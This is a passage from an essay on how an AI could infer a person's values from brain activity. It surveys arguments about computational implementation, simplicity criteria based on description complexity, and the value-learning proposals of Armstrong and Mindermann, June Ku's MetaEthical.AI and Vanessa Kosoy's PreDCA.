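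Neuroscientists have used surrounding structures to identify the function of a real cell. A large neuron in the locust's visual system helps the insect escape from objects on a collision course. One zone of the cell combines a signal about the object's speed with one about its size. Taken alone, the zone can be described as adding the two signals or, if they are logarithms, as multiplying the original quantities, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues found evidence that the cell's input branches compress the signals roughly logarithmically and that the part that starts its output roughly undoes the compression, which favours multiplication. Fresco and colleagues note that this work on one neuron has taken more than 20 years.

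They also admit that the method gives a relative answer. If the neighbouring structures compute something, we would need further neighbours to determine which function they compute. The chain may end at structures that don't compute at all. The merge zone might also multiply for the escape circuit and add for some other circuit. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains may exploit this to save resources.

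### Could one brain have two minds?

Shagrir extends the argument from gates to minds. He describes another three-level gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. This gate computes AND whether medium counts as true or false. A chain of four gates that alternates this one with gates like Mara's computes AND, AND, AND, AND when only high counts as true, and AND, OR, AND, OR when medium does too. The same convention must apply to every gate in the chain, so the second algorithm comes from the choice of gates, not from reinterpreting them one at a time.

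Shagrir argues that an engineer with enough gates of this sort could build a system that runs an automaton complex enough for a mind and, in the same wires, another equally complex automaton. If running the right automaton is enough to have a mind, as Chalmers holds, the system could have two minds, or even two copies of one mind in different states. For example, when both inputs to Shagrir's second gate are medium, it computes "false and false, so false" under one convention and "true and true, so true" under the other. He imagines one copy seeing an entirely red ball while the other sees an entirely blue one.

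Shagrir doesn't claim that human brains are like this, and he has no general proof. Three-level gates can't implement every pair of circuits. For example, no such gate can compute NOT under both conventions. A medium input counts as false under the strict convention, so the output must be high, but it counts as true under the lenient one, so the output must be low. Four levels could carry two independent values, but at least one of the groupings would have to join voltages that are not next to each other, which looks more like Putnam's construction. A single gate can be ambiguous, but the inference from that to two complete human minds is much less secure.

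Chalmers had already allowed for two minds in one object. He says that if a powerful future computer ran two complex AI programs at once, we would naturally expect two minds. He therefore suggests that mental properties belong to a pair of a system and an automaton, not to the system alone. On this view, if Mara's brain ran a strict automaton and a lenient one, each complex enough for a mind, their values would not contradict each other, because each set would belong to a different pair.

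This protects Chalmers's theory better than it helps an AI. An AI that had to serve Mara would find two candidates and still need to know which one was Mara, or whether it had two people to serve. Ordinary inner conflict is different because it may involve separate processes pulling in different directions, whereas here a single process has two descriptions.

In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argues that the possibility of one brain having two minds undermines Chalmers's view that the right computational structure is sufficient for a mind. He argues that it also creates problems about knowledge and calls into question the assumption that mental facts depend on physical ones. Elsewhere, he holds that the additional minds would be deluded and would not affect what the body does. An AI might reasonably ignore a mind that doesn't influence behaviour, but when movement is graded,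 it can be unclear which of the two minds does.

### The multiple-computations theorem

In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) argue that the ambiguity follows from statistical mechanics, the part of physics that relates exact states to overall properties such as temperature. At each moment a system is in one exact state. Temperature, volume and voltage describe that state only partially, by grouping together exact states that share some feature, and there are infinitely many ways to group them. As in Putnam's proof, different groupings give different computations for the same motion, and fundamental physics makes no grouping more real than another.

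The strongest form of this argument uses the simple mapping account, which Chalmers rejects. For stricter accounts, Hemmo and Shenker claim only that some sufficiently complex systems implement more than one computation, and they rely on examples such as Shagrir's. For anyone who insists on strong conditionals, the theorem therefore depends on those examples.

Hemmo and Shenker separately argue that a system's interactions with its environment don't by themselves settle which grouping is relevant. A muscle responds to certain voltages in the brain, which seems to single them out, but the muscle also has many features. Its electrical interaction with the brain links one feature of the muscle to one feature of the brain, while its gravitational interaction links a different pair. To prefer the electrical pair, we need a reason to prefer one feature of the muscle, and adding another observer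 repeats the problem. Hemmo and Shenker think that relying on what we ordinarily call behaviour would stop the regress, but only by reducing the mind to dispositions to behave.

Their own solution is an identity theory, which holds that a particular physical feature of the brain is identical to the person's experience. That feature is special whatever surrounds the brain, so it singles out a grouping. The theory implies that there is a fact about Mara, but to use it an AI would have to know which physical features are identical to which mental states. The theory also makes computation inessential to the mind, so it offers little support for finding values by looking for an algorithm.

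### Physics, content or no single answer

Dewhurst also appeals to physics, but identifies a computation by the specific voltages involved. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. An AI studying only Mara's brain could accept that, but it would still have to work out what she approves of from a list of voltages.

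Shagrir prefers to answer this by appealing to content, meaning what a system's states represent. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a comment on a 2025 book by the philosopher Frances Egan, he describes one gate connected to a robot arm in two ways. In the first, touching a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. In the second, touch produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched. We would explain the movement by OR in the first case and by AND in the second, and Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent makes the difference. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts are enough, namely which voltages the gate receives and how it responds to them.

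For the arm, Egan's reply seems sufficient, because the complete policy is clear once we include the sensors and the motor. It helps less with Mara's graded cooperation, where we can know every causal step from input to movement and still not know whether medium counts as approval. An appeal to content needs an independent way to find out what the medium signal means, and if we find out by examining causes and effects, the same problem may return.

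One could also accept that there is no single answer. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) defines indeterminacy as there being no fact about which of several functions a system is computing. An AI acting for Mara could accept this and go ahead only when every admissible reading of her brain approves. It would then follow the strict reading in all nine cases, since the strict reading approves of nothing that the lenient one rejects. The rule would have the same effect as deciding that Mara is strict, even though it looks neutral between the two readings.

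## Can the simplest mapping be singled out as the right one?

The causal tests leave an AI with two readings of Mara, one strict and one lenient. Engineers don't face this choice with a computer, because its designers decided in advance which voltages stand for which digits. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) calls such a plan a "computational blueprint". Natural systems have no such blueprint, so a single brain may count as performing infinitely many computations, depending on the map used to decode its states.

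An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest map. Putnam's way of matching a rock to an automaton seems contrived partly because nobody could state it briefly. To make brevity exact, fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program in its language. The description complexity of an object x is

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length in bits of a program p, and U(p) is what U outputs when it runs p.

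Most objects have no description much shorter than a list of their parts. There are 8^1000 = 2^3000 ways to label 1,000 moments with eight labels, but fewer than 2^2990 programs shorter than 2,990 bits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these labelings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than a list of the labels at three bits each.

### Ranking interpretations by length

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) uses this measure to choose between rival computational descriptions of one object. It defines an interpretation as an ordered pair of functions, I = (S, C), where S maps states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine, and C maps each input of the machine to an intervention on the system. For the pond animal, S might map drive-cell voltages above 0 to High, and C might map the input "sweet" to switching on the sugar sensor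 and leaving the other one off. Any claim about what the machine would do in other circumstances must correspond to a true claim about the system, much as Chalmers requires.

Of two interpretations that pass this test, the better one has the lower K(I), the length of the shortest program that computes both S and C. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, describes K(I) as the least information anyone needs to use the object as a given kind of machine. According to Williams, an object "more genuinely" implements one machine than another if its best interpretation as the first is better than its best interpretation as the second, so implementation comes in degrees.

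Suppose someone says that a rock and a small circuit of three wires, each at either high or low voltage, both run an eight-state automaton that receives unpredictable inputs over 1,000 moments. For the circuit, the mapping is a rule: read each wire as 1 above one volt and as 0 otherwise, then take the three digits as the number of the state. Written in a compact language, this rule might take 100 bits, whether it covers 1,000 moments or a million. For the rock, Putnam's method lists a formal state for each moment, which takes 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 bits, or 3 million bits for a million moments.

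Putnam's own automata have no input, so matching them takes a simpler mapping than this. An eight-state automaton without input starts repeating within eight steps, so a short program can generate all 1,000 labels from the automaton's table. The mapping also needs a rule for identifying the moment from the rock's condition, and a readable clock in the rock would provide one. The same problem arises with a person carrying a video camera, since a program can run any automaton on the recording.

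In these cases the mapping contains the automaton's table, so it is short only if the automaton is. Millhouse allows for this by judging the length of an interpretation relative to K(M), the complexity of the machine itself, though he admits in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that he had been vague about what K(M) is. Suppose the shortest description of Wordstar takes a million bits. The mapping for a computer that runs Wordstar only needs to describe how the memory stores its contents, which might take a few thousand bits, but the mapping for Searle's wall would have to include all of Wordstar.

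### When the interpreter does the computing

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) reaches a similar verdict in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He considers a waterfall that turns each of n possible starting states into a different final state. For any rearrangement of n items, the states can be numbered so that the waterfall computes it, even if the rearrangement encodes good chess moves. But to get a move, a player would have to translate the chess position into a starting state and then translate the final state into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is one that plays equally well without it, using similar amounts of time and memory.

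Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest of the problems that computers can solve efficiently. They call a problem hardest if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. If the translator has enough computing power to solve the problems itself, every problem in the class qualifies, because the translator can solve the original problem and ignore the one it is translating into. Theorists therefore limit the translator to a weaker kind of computation, often one with very little memory. Aaronson applies the same rule to the claim that a waterfall plays chess. He argues that the claim has content only if someone can show the equivalence by a method too weak to play chess on its own.

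To find Fred's affection for Steve in a rock, someone would have to write a mapping that already contained a model of an affectionate Fred. An AI that used the mapping would learn only what that person had put into it. Mallah's empty scale has the same problem.

Aaronson's test measures computational effort, while description complexity measures only length. A program containing just the rules of chess and an instruction to search every possible continuation is short and plays perfectly, but Aaronson suggests it would take around 10^60 steps to run. By length alone, a mapping that used this program to label the waterfall's states would look simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two measures that include time. Leonid Levin's adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, which for 10^60 steps is only about 200 bits. The other adds the running time itself, which makes the mapping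 hopelessly complex.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) answers Putnam with conditional complexity, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If a wall's earlier state determines its later one, then K(later | earlier) is much smaller than K(later), and relabeling the states does not make them independent outputs. The wall therefore scores close to zero for intelligence. This separates walls from brains, but it doesn't help us choose between the two readings of Mara's brain, because its outputs are the same on both.

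### Variables that move around

Genuine mappings can look complicated too. In 2006 Joslin pointed to cases in which one machine implements another by running a program, including virtual memory, where a variable has no fixed physical location. A mapping that listed every variable's location at every moment would grow with time, like the table for the rock, even though the computer really is running the program.

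Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that these cases may even favour simplicity over rival criteria. Whenever the program needs the variable, the computer finds it using a stored table of locations and one fixed procedure. A mapping can use the same table and procedure, so it need not grow each time the variable moves.

Joslin also imagined a harmless virus that moves between computers, calculates a few more digits of π at each stop and takes the digits with it. Millhouse thinks his criterion gives the right answer at every stop, but he notes that nobody in this literature seems to have asked what makes the stops parts of one continuing computation. The same question may arise for brains. If the cells that carry a person's credences change over the years, the mapping stays short only if some compact rule describes the change. Millhouse doesn't treat the criterion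 as finished, and in the same paper he raises a new problem for simplicity-based criteria and offers only a tentative solution.

### Paying for what a mapping leaves out

The simplest mapping of all sends every physical state to the single state of a one-state machine. It takes a few bits, satisfies every strong conditional and works for any object, so ranking by K(I) alone would always select it. Adjusting for the complexity of the machine guards against this, but a more explicit solution is a two-part code. One part describes the model, and the other describes whatever the model leaves unexplained. For a record of what a system does, including how it responds to interventions, the total is

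L = K(M) + K(I) + K(record | M, I).

Suppose the three-wire circuit receives one unpredictable binary input at each of 1,000 moments. Listing the states of the wires takes 3,000 bits. An eight-state machine with two possible inputs has a table of 16 rows at three bits each, or 48 bits. If that machine is the right one, someone who knows the starting state and the inputs can work out every later state of the wires. The last row below uses a machine unrelated to the circuit, with a table that matches its states to the wires at each moment. The lengths are approximate.

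| Model | Machine | Mapping | Left to describe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,010 |
| Eight states, short rule | 48 | 100 | 1,003 | 1,151 |
| Eight states, table of moments | 48 | 3,000 | 1,003 | 4,051 |

The middle model wins because it is the only one that uses a regularity in the circuit. Related methods, such as sophistication and Kolmogorov structure functions, also separate the pattern in an object from its random detail. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* uses them to discuss how physical systems become complex.

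A drawback of using the two-part code to find values is that it scores a model by how many bits it explains, however little those bits matter. Suppose describing Fred's hatred of Steve takes 200 bits, but including it shortens the rest of the description by only 50 because the hatred affects little of his brain activity. The shortest total description would then omit the hatred and treat its effects as unexplained detail. Adding many interventions that involve Steve to the record would bring the hatred back, but then the answer would depend on which interventions someone chose to include.

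### Close rivals and the choice of language

The invariance theorem limits how much description complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every object x. This holds because some program of length c lets U run V's programs, and putting it in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U.

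The constant doesn't depend on x, so changing the language can't reverse the order of two mappings whose lengths differ by enough. If each machine can imitate the other with a 500-bit program, a difference of more than 1,000 bits is enough. The rock's table and the circuit's rule differ by 2,900 bits, so their order stays the same.

Mara's two readings are much closer. The strict reading counts a voltage as "good" above 5 volts, and the lenient one above 3. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 11, so the lenient mapping is one digit shorter. If we measure in units of five volts, the thresholds become 1 and 0.6, and the strict mapping is shorter. An AI that picked the shortest program would therefore serve the strict or the lenient reading of her values depending on which units its programmers chose.

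The theorem also does not limit how large the constant can be. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for a favoured description and every rival description is extremely long. They call the question of what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem.

Even in an agreed language, no program can calculate K(x) for every x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print such a string. People can find upper limits on K by searching for shorter programs, but they can't in general know whether they have found the shortest. A mapping that looks more complex than another today might turn out to be simpler once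 someone finds a shorter program for it. Measures that include running time avoid this problem, because only finitely many programs could score better than the best one found so far, and each would have to finish within a limited time. But these measures require choosing how many steps count as much as one bit.

One alternative to using only the shortest program that produces an object is to count every such program, giving shorter ones more weight. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes the measure −log₂ Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all those programs and |p| is the length of program p in bits. Two 17-bit programs count as much as one 16-bit program. If a 4-bit program predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs predict 1, the shortest program predicts 0, but 1 has more total weight (3/32 against 1/16).

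The proposal is attractive because arbitrary conventions, such as which corner of a room a drawing program treats as the origin, no longer make an object more complex when every convention gives an equally short program. Whether we call a high voltage true or false is a convention of this kind. But according to a note added later, the two measures differ for finite strings by at most a constant that depends on the language, so the new measure can't be relied on to choose between mappings of nearly equal complexity either.

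### A person who wants nothing

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that opposite reward functions are about equally complex is one part of a larger result. The other part concerns readings on which a person has no recognisable values. Any policy, Fred's included, splits into a planner and a reward function in these three ways:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always produces Fred's policy, and every action has reward 0. Fred wants nothing.
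- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and whatever Fred does has reward 1 while everything else has 0. Fred wants only to do exactly what he does.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever Fred does has reward −1 while everything else has 0. Fred always does the one thing he dislikes.

All three odd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits Fred's behaviour. Take any planner p and reward function R that fit it. Running p on R produces his policy π, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of the instruction to run p on R. Any of the three odd pairs can be built from π with a few more instructions, of length at most b, so K(odd pair) ≤ K(π) + b. Therefore K(odd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The argument requires a language in which these extra instructions are short,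 as they are in ordinary programming languages. Including running time doesn't change the result much, since a planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible split is longer than these odd ones. Their reason is that a sensible account of a person has to contain a great deal that the policy doesn't. It must state which choices are errors and how large the errors are, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. These judgments vary between cultures, and even one person's can change with the order of the questions. A defender of simplicity could reply that if Fred's brain really does work by pursuing goals, the sensible split may be the shortest way to generate his behaviour. The proof allows for this, because it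 shows only that the odd splits are within a constant of the shortest.

Evidence from inside the brain counts against the reading on which Fred wants nothing. That reading leaves most of what happens between his senses and his muscles unexplained, and a two-part code has to encode all of that activity separately, which makes the total description longer. The same evidence doesn't help against reversal, because the food-lover and the blunderer assign the same jobs to the same cells. The food-lover is a few bits shorter in a language with a built-in instruction to take the highest value, but the blunderer may be shorter in a language with a built-in instruction to take the lowest. Weighting all programs doesn't separate them either. If d extra bits are enough to turn any program for either reading into a program for the other, the total weights of the two readings differ by a factor of at most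 2^d.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. A program for the first Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. A program for the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would show which Alice we have if its variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody has named the variables in a brain. The causes of a brain signal might show whether it concerns the cards or Bob's behaviour, but not whether a high value means that winning is good or bad.

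## How does MetaEthical.AI choose one decision algorithm for a brain?

Description length alone is not enough to distinguish an animal that loves food from one that hates it and always picks the option it likes less. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI keeps Chalmers's causal conditions and the preference for short descriptions, and adds a preference for interpretations in which the brain is rational. Ku introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) as a program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. Ku summed it up as "AIXI for Friendliness", referring to a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real machine could run.

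### Two routes to the same decision

The program takes as input a causal Markov model of the world and of each adult brain in it. Such a model specifies how each variable's next value depends on the present values. Running it forward produces an ordinary causal model in which every variable appears once per moment. This suits brains because their cells influence one another in loops, and having a separate copy of each cell for each moment unrolls the loops.

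A candidate must have the mathematical form of a decision algorithm. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), describes a decision algorithm as a tuple, an ordered list of parts that include credences and two kinds of utility function. A first-order utility function scores outcomes in the world, and a higher-order one scores ways of valuing and deciding. An automaton with a single rule that maps sensory input to muscle output therefore doesn't qualify, even if it reproduces a person's whole policy.

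Next, the candidate needs an implementation mapping f from brain states to states of the algorithm. Let T be the brain's own step from one state to the next, and D the algorithm's step. Ku requires that

f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

for every brain state b. In the pond animal, suppose the taste cell is at 1 because the water is sweet. One route lets the brain run first: the drive cell goes to +4 millivolts, which f translates as an expected utility of +0.4. The other route translates first: f turns the taste cell's 1 into a credence of 0.7, from which the algorithm computes the same +0.4. If f translated the drive cell at 5 millivolts per unit of utility instead of 10, the first route would give +0.8 and the mapping would fail. Ku checks the responses to all possible inputs, so this condition does the work of Chalmers's strong conditionals.

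### Adding the intentional stance

Many mappings pass this test. To choose among them, Ku combines Chalmers's ideas with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a strategy for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. People predict chess computers' moves this way without knowing anything about their code. Ku treats the resulting beliefs and desires as real rather than as convenient fictions. A physical state that plays the role of a desire is a desire, and the intentional stance helps to specify that role.

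Four desiderata turn this into a ranking. The best decision algorithm for a brain

- compresses the brain's transition function well
- is probabilistically coherent, including with the causal models it represents
- is instrumentally rational by its first-order and higher-order utility functions
- is ambitious, which means that it explains as much as possible.

Coherence and instrumental rationality make up what Ku calls charity, a preference for interpretations on which the system makes sense. Someone who is sure that a switch turns on a lamp and that the switch is on should also be confident that the lamp is lit. An interpretation that attributes the first two beliefs to a brain but not the third scores lower.

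Charity settles one of the earlier puzzles by favoring the food-lover over the blunderer, who is instrumentally irrational. It doesn't rule out the deluded animal, because neither coherence nor instrumental rationality requires true beliefs.

In a separate discussion of consciousness, Ku gave a reason that would exclude this animal too. Ku argued that if we can read a speaker either as saying false things nearly all the time or as often speaking the truth, we need a compelling reason to choose the first reading. Applied to beliefs, that principle favours the food-lover. But it goes beyond the four desiderata, and it needs an account of what the animal's states are about. Ku supplies that account through a separate theory of reference that starts from sense data.

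### Mara's gate under the four desiderata

The three-level gate, with its strict and lenient readings, is a harder test because neither reading makes Mara irrational. Under both, she approves of exactly the plans she wants, so the two readings score equally on charity.

The strict and lenient readings also tie on compression. The gate has nine combinations of inputs and three possible outputs for each, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 possible gates, and picking one takes about 14.3 bits. Under the strict reading, one output is high and the other eight are not, which leaves 2^8 = 256 possible gates, or 8 bits. Under the lenient reading, one output is low and the other eight are not, which also leaves 8 bits. Each reading saves 6.3 bits, before counting the length of the reading itself. The difference in length depends on the programming language.

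A third candidate, which keeps all three levels, does better on ambition because its rule is short and explains everything about the gate. Ku's method would probably choose this algorithm.

That leaves the utility of a medium plan undetermined. Ku's first version used ordinal utility functions, which rank outcomes without fixing the distances between them. A commenter on the outline asked how the combined ranking of outcomes could decide between the median outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the functions should rank gambles over outcomes (lotteries) as well as outcomes. The same change would give a medium plan a definite value for Mara, but only if something in her brain ranks gambles, and the gate does not.

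### The price of a lapse

The desiderata can conflict, as they do for Arbital's pizza eater, whose preferences among three toppings run in a circle. The two routes must always agree, so the algorithm has to reproduce every choice the eater makes.

One candidate gives the person utilities for six outcomes instead of three, such as "onions when pineapple was the alternative". In this candidate, the person never makes a mistake but cares about which topping was turned down. Another candidate ranks the toppings and adds a glitch that reverses one choice. It may be shorter than the first, but it is less rational. It also comes in three versions, because three different rankings each fit two of the three choices, and the choices don't show which one is the glitch.

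If charity weighs heavily, the first candidate wins, and a muddle is interpreted as a refined taste. If compression weighs heavily, a candidate that includes a glitch may win, but the three versions tie. To return one best algorithm, a program has to set how many extra bits of description it will accept to avoid attributing a lapse in rationality. Facts about the brain don't determine that number. Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call it a normative assumption.

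Charity can also make an irrational habit look like a reasonable response to a false belief. In the experiment with social security numbers, a charitable interpreter could say that the subjects let the digits affect what they paid because they thought the digits carried information about quality. Again, the desiderata do not penalise this belief for being absurd, although they may penalise it for fitting badly with the subjects' other beliefs about social security numbers.

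In Ku's defence, charity applies only to mappings that have already passed the causal test and that compress well, so it can't make a stone count as a deliberator. A human brain also has far more internal structure than three choices of pizza, and a ranking that recurs in memory, planning and speech would compress much more than a glitch. My guess is that this would settle most everyday cases and leave the close ones to the exchange rate.

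A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk raised a more basic doubt by asking for whom a decision algorithm is the "better explanation" of a brain. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every particle and can calculate everything, would predict a person perfectly without mentioning wants or beliefs. The commenter would want to tell such a being to model people by people's own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. Compression gives a partial answer, because the length of a description doesn't depend on who reads it. But a decision algorithm drops most of the physical detail in the demon's complete description, so preferring the algorithm requires first deciding how much detail to give up.

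### From the algorithm to the values

After choosing an algorithm, Ku looks for the utility function it would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value", rather than simply reading off its first-order utility function. These are higher-order decisions, about what to value or how to decide. Fred's hatred of Steve is part of his first-order values, and his conviction that hatred never justifies killing is plausibly part of the higher-order standard he would use to revise them.

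Ku first tried to extract these higher-order criteria and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for that. The final specification simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions, weighting each continuation by its optimality, agential identity and likelihood. Optimality is how well the changes in its values satisfy the person's higher-order criteria. Agential identity is how free those changes are from other causes, such as noise, bias or mere association.

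Suppose Fred has only three possible futures and the three factors multiply. With invented numbers:

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects and gives up the hatred | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Goes on brooding | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Becomes gentle after a head injury | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3% |

The reflective Fred gets more weight than the brooding one, although he is much less likely. The injured Fred's values meet his own standards, but he did not reach them by following those standards, so he gets almost no weight.

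A commenter on the outline doubted that anyone could say what counts as a distortion, since one person's bias may be another's taste and much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that isn't governed by satisfying higher-order criteria. The specification doesn't list biases or assume what people's higher-order criteria are. Ku doesn't believe in norms that bind all agents, and expects human criteria to overlap a good deal but differ subtly with development and environment.

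With this reply, the difficulty becomes how to choose the algorithm. Changes that follow from Fred's habit of deferring to his friends are legitimate if the chosen algorithm treats the habit as a higher-order criterion, but distortions if it treats the habit as a mere cause. A commenter on the 2021 talk worried about such a case, in which competition for status makes people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Ku answered that status games are one cause of people's views, but that the method follows the paths of correct reasoning instead. This answer works if the wish to freeze is only a bias. If the wish is a higher-order criterion, Ku holds that it counts as a reason, which the person's other criteria may overrule.

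Ku also contrasted the method with an earlier proposal by Christiano, which simulates a whole person reflecting under good conditions. Ku objected that the simulation keeps the person's biases and might stagnate or slowly turn into somebody else. But MetaEthical.AI also simulates whole continuations, so its advantage depends on its weights for optimality and agential identity, and those weights depend on having picked the right algorithm.

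In the last step, Ku translates each person's utility function into terms of events in the world and combines them with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many rankings into one. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity. The same commenter who raised the problem of gambles noticed that the result depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose one person ranks A above B1 and B1 above B2, and another ranks B1 above B2 and B2 above A. They disagree about two pairs, but only one if both regard B1 and B2 as the same outcome. Ku's initial version takes the division of the world into outcomes as given.

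### What would have to be computed

One reader of the first post expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps a brain to the values of its rational self. Ku replied that only description complexity is uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it. According to Ku, the rest is computable in principle, though possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential".

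Even a brain of just ten cells that are each on or off has 2^10 = 1,024 states. There are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, mappings that sort those states into just two groups, and a search would have to consider each of them along with the possible algorithms. With the finite approximation, the AI would attribute different values to a person whose brain had not changed if a longer search found a shorter program for a different mapping.

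At the time of that exchange, about 42 percent of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Ku described the work as a scaffold in which others could replace any component with a different philosophical theory. Another commenter thought it unworkable in practice but useful as a model of the ideal, like AIXI. Ku's public posts contain no version of the specification later than the one in the 2021 talk.

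### Kosoy's test for a running program

Vanessa Kosoy's approach starts from the universe instead of the brain and has no implementation mapping. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes an agent whose hypotheses cover physical states and program outputs together. The agent may be unsure what a program outputs, just as it may be unsure about a physical fact. A program is running if a different output would have made the physical world different.

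Suppose a hypothesis implies that a certain cell fires with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share 0.3 of their probability on firing and 0.2 on not firing, so they overlap by 0.5. Within that overlap, the physics is the same whatever the program outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such cases the probability that the program is not running is at most the overlap, here 0.5. If the distributions did not overlap, the program would definitely be running.

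Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform. It needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one to represent ignorance that has no definite odds. With a single distribution, the test counts almost every program as always running. Even with infra-Bayesian hypotheses, it only half answers the triviality arguments. It can establish that a program is running but can never establish that one is not, because a closer look at the world might reveal small-scale features that depend on the program. For example, it can't completely rule out that a stone is running Fred. Kosoy and Appel accept this limit so that learning more detail only ever narrows the agent's uncertainty.

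### What a program wants

Kosoy's alignment protocol, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), builds on this test. Under each hypothesis about the world, the AI looks for its own precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. It discards hypotheses with hostile precursors, such as aliens simulating our world to deceive it, and pursues a combination of the human precursors' utility functions. Because a precursor acts before the AI exists, the AI gains nothing by changing its users' values afterwards.

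Infinitely many programs could produce what a user does, so PreDCA also needs a rule for choosing one. It uses a score for how well a program G serves a utility function U:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as G's policy]

The probability that G has utility function U is then proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), and the AI chooses the program with the highest g − K(U).

The pond animal has 2^4 = 16 possible policies, one for each way of assigning approach or withdrawal to the four sensor conditions. If all 16 are equally likely and the food-lover's credences are accurate, the food-lover has g = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, because no other policy does as well at getting food. If the animal hates food, all 16 policies do at least as well as its own, so g = 0. This excludes the blunderer. It also excludes the deluded animal, since the probabilities of finding food come from a prior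 that the assessor supplies, not from credences attributed to the animal. Unlike Kosoy's score, Ku's method attributes beliefs and utilities together, so it can offset a change in one with a change in the other.

But the AI can no longer conclude that the animal is honestly mistaken either. If all the water in the pond contained good food, 15 of the 16 policies would do at least as well as the animal's at getting it, and g would fall to 0.1 bits. The utility function "approach sweet water that isn't bitter" would still score 4 bits. Unless that function took about four more bits to describe, the AI would conclude that the animal dislikes bitterness, not that it wrongly expects bitter water to hold no food. The result for Mara's gate is the same as under Ku's compression. Of the 19,683 possible tables, 256 satisfy the strict reading and 256 satisfy the lenient one, so g is 6.3 bits for each.

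The score deals better with the reading on which Fred wants only to do exactly what he does. If all policies are equally likely, that reading can score highest, because almost no random policy matches Fred's, which makes g very large. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. A random policy then matches Fred's with probability about 2^(−K(π)), where π is his policy, so g is about K(π). Describing the utility function also takes about K(π) bits, so the two roughly cancel.

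A commenter on Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) pointed out a problem with the same baseline. A program that pursues U by searching through all possible plans can be very short, little more than U plus a general search procedure. The baseline then makes its policy fairly likely, so g can exceed K(U) by no more than a constant, and an extremely capable agent scores as barely an agent. Kosoy agreed the point was important and expects a realistic version to count running time, which would penalize exhaustive search. Another commenter refuted a conjecture that a utility function would be essentially unique by showing that changing what happens after an action the agent never takes can leave its best policy unchanged. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated and listed possible repairs.

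By then Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. Its underlying theory also conflicted with human values. In the original version, running more computations can never increase an agent's loss. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must then be the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never be bad. But many people think some lives are worse than no life. About a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from 2025, gives new definitions that remove the restriction.

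### Locating a file instead of a mind

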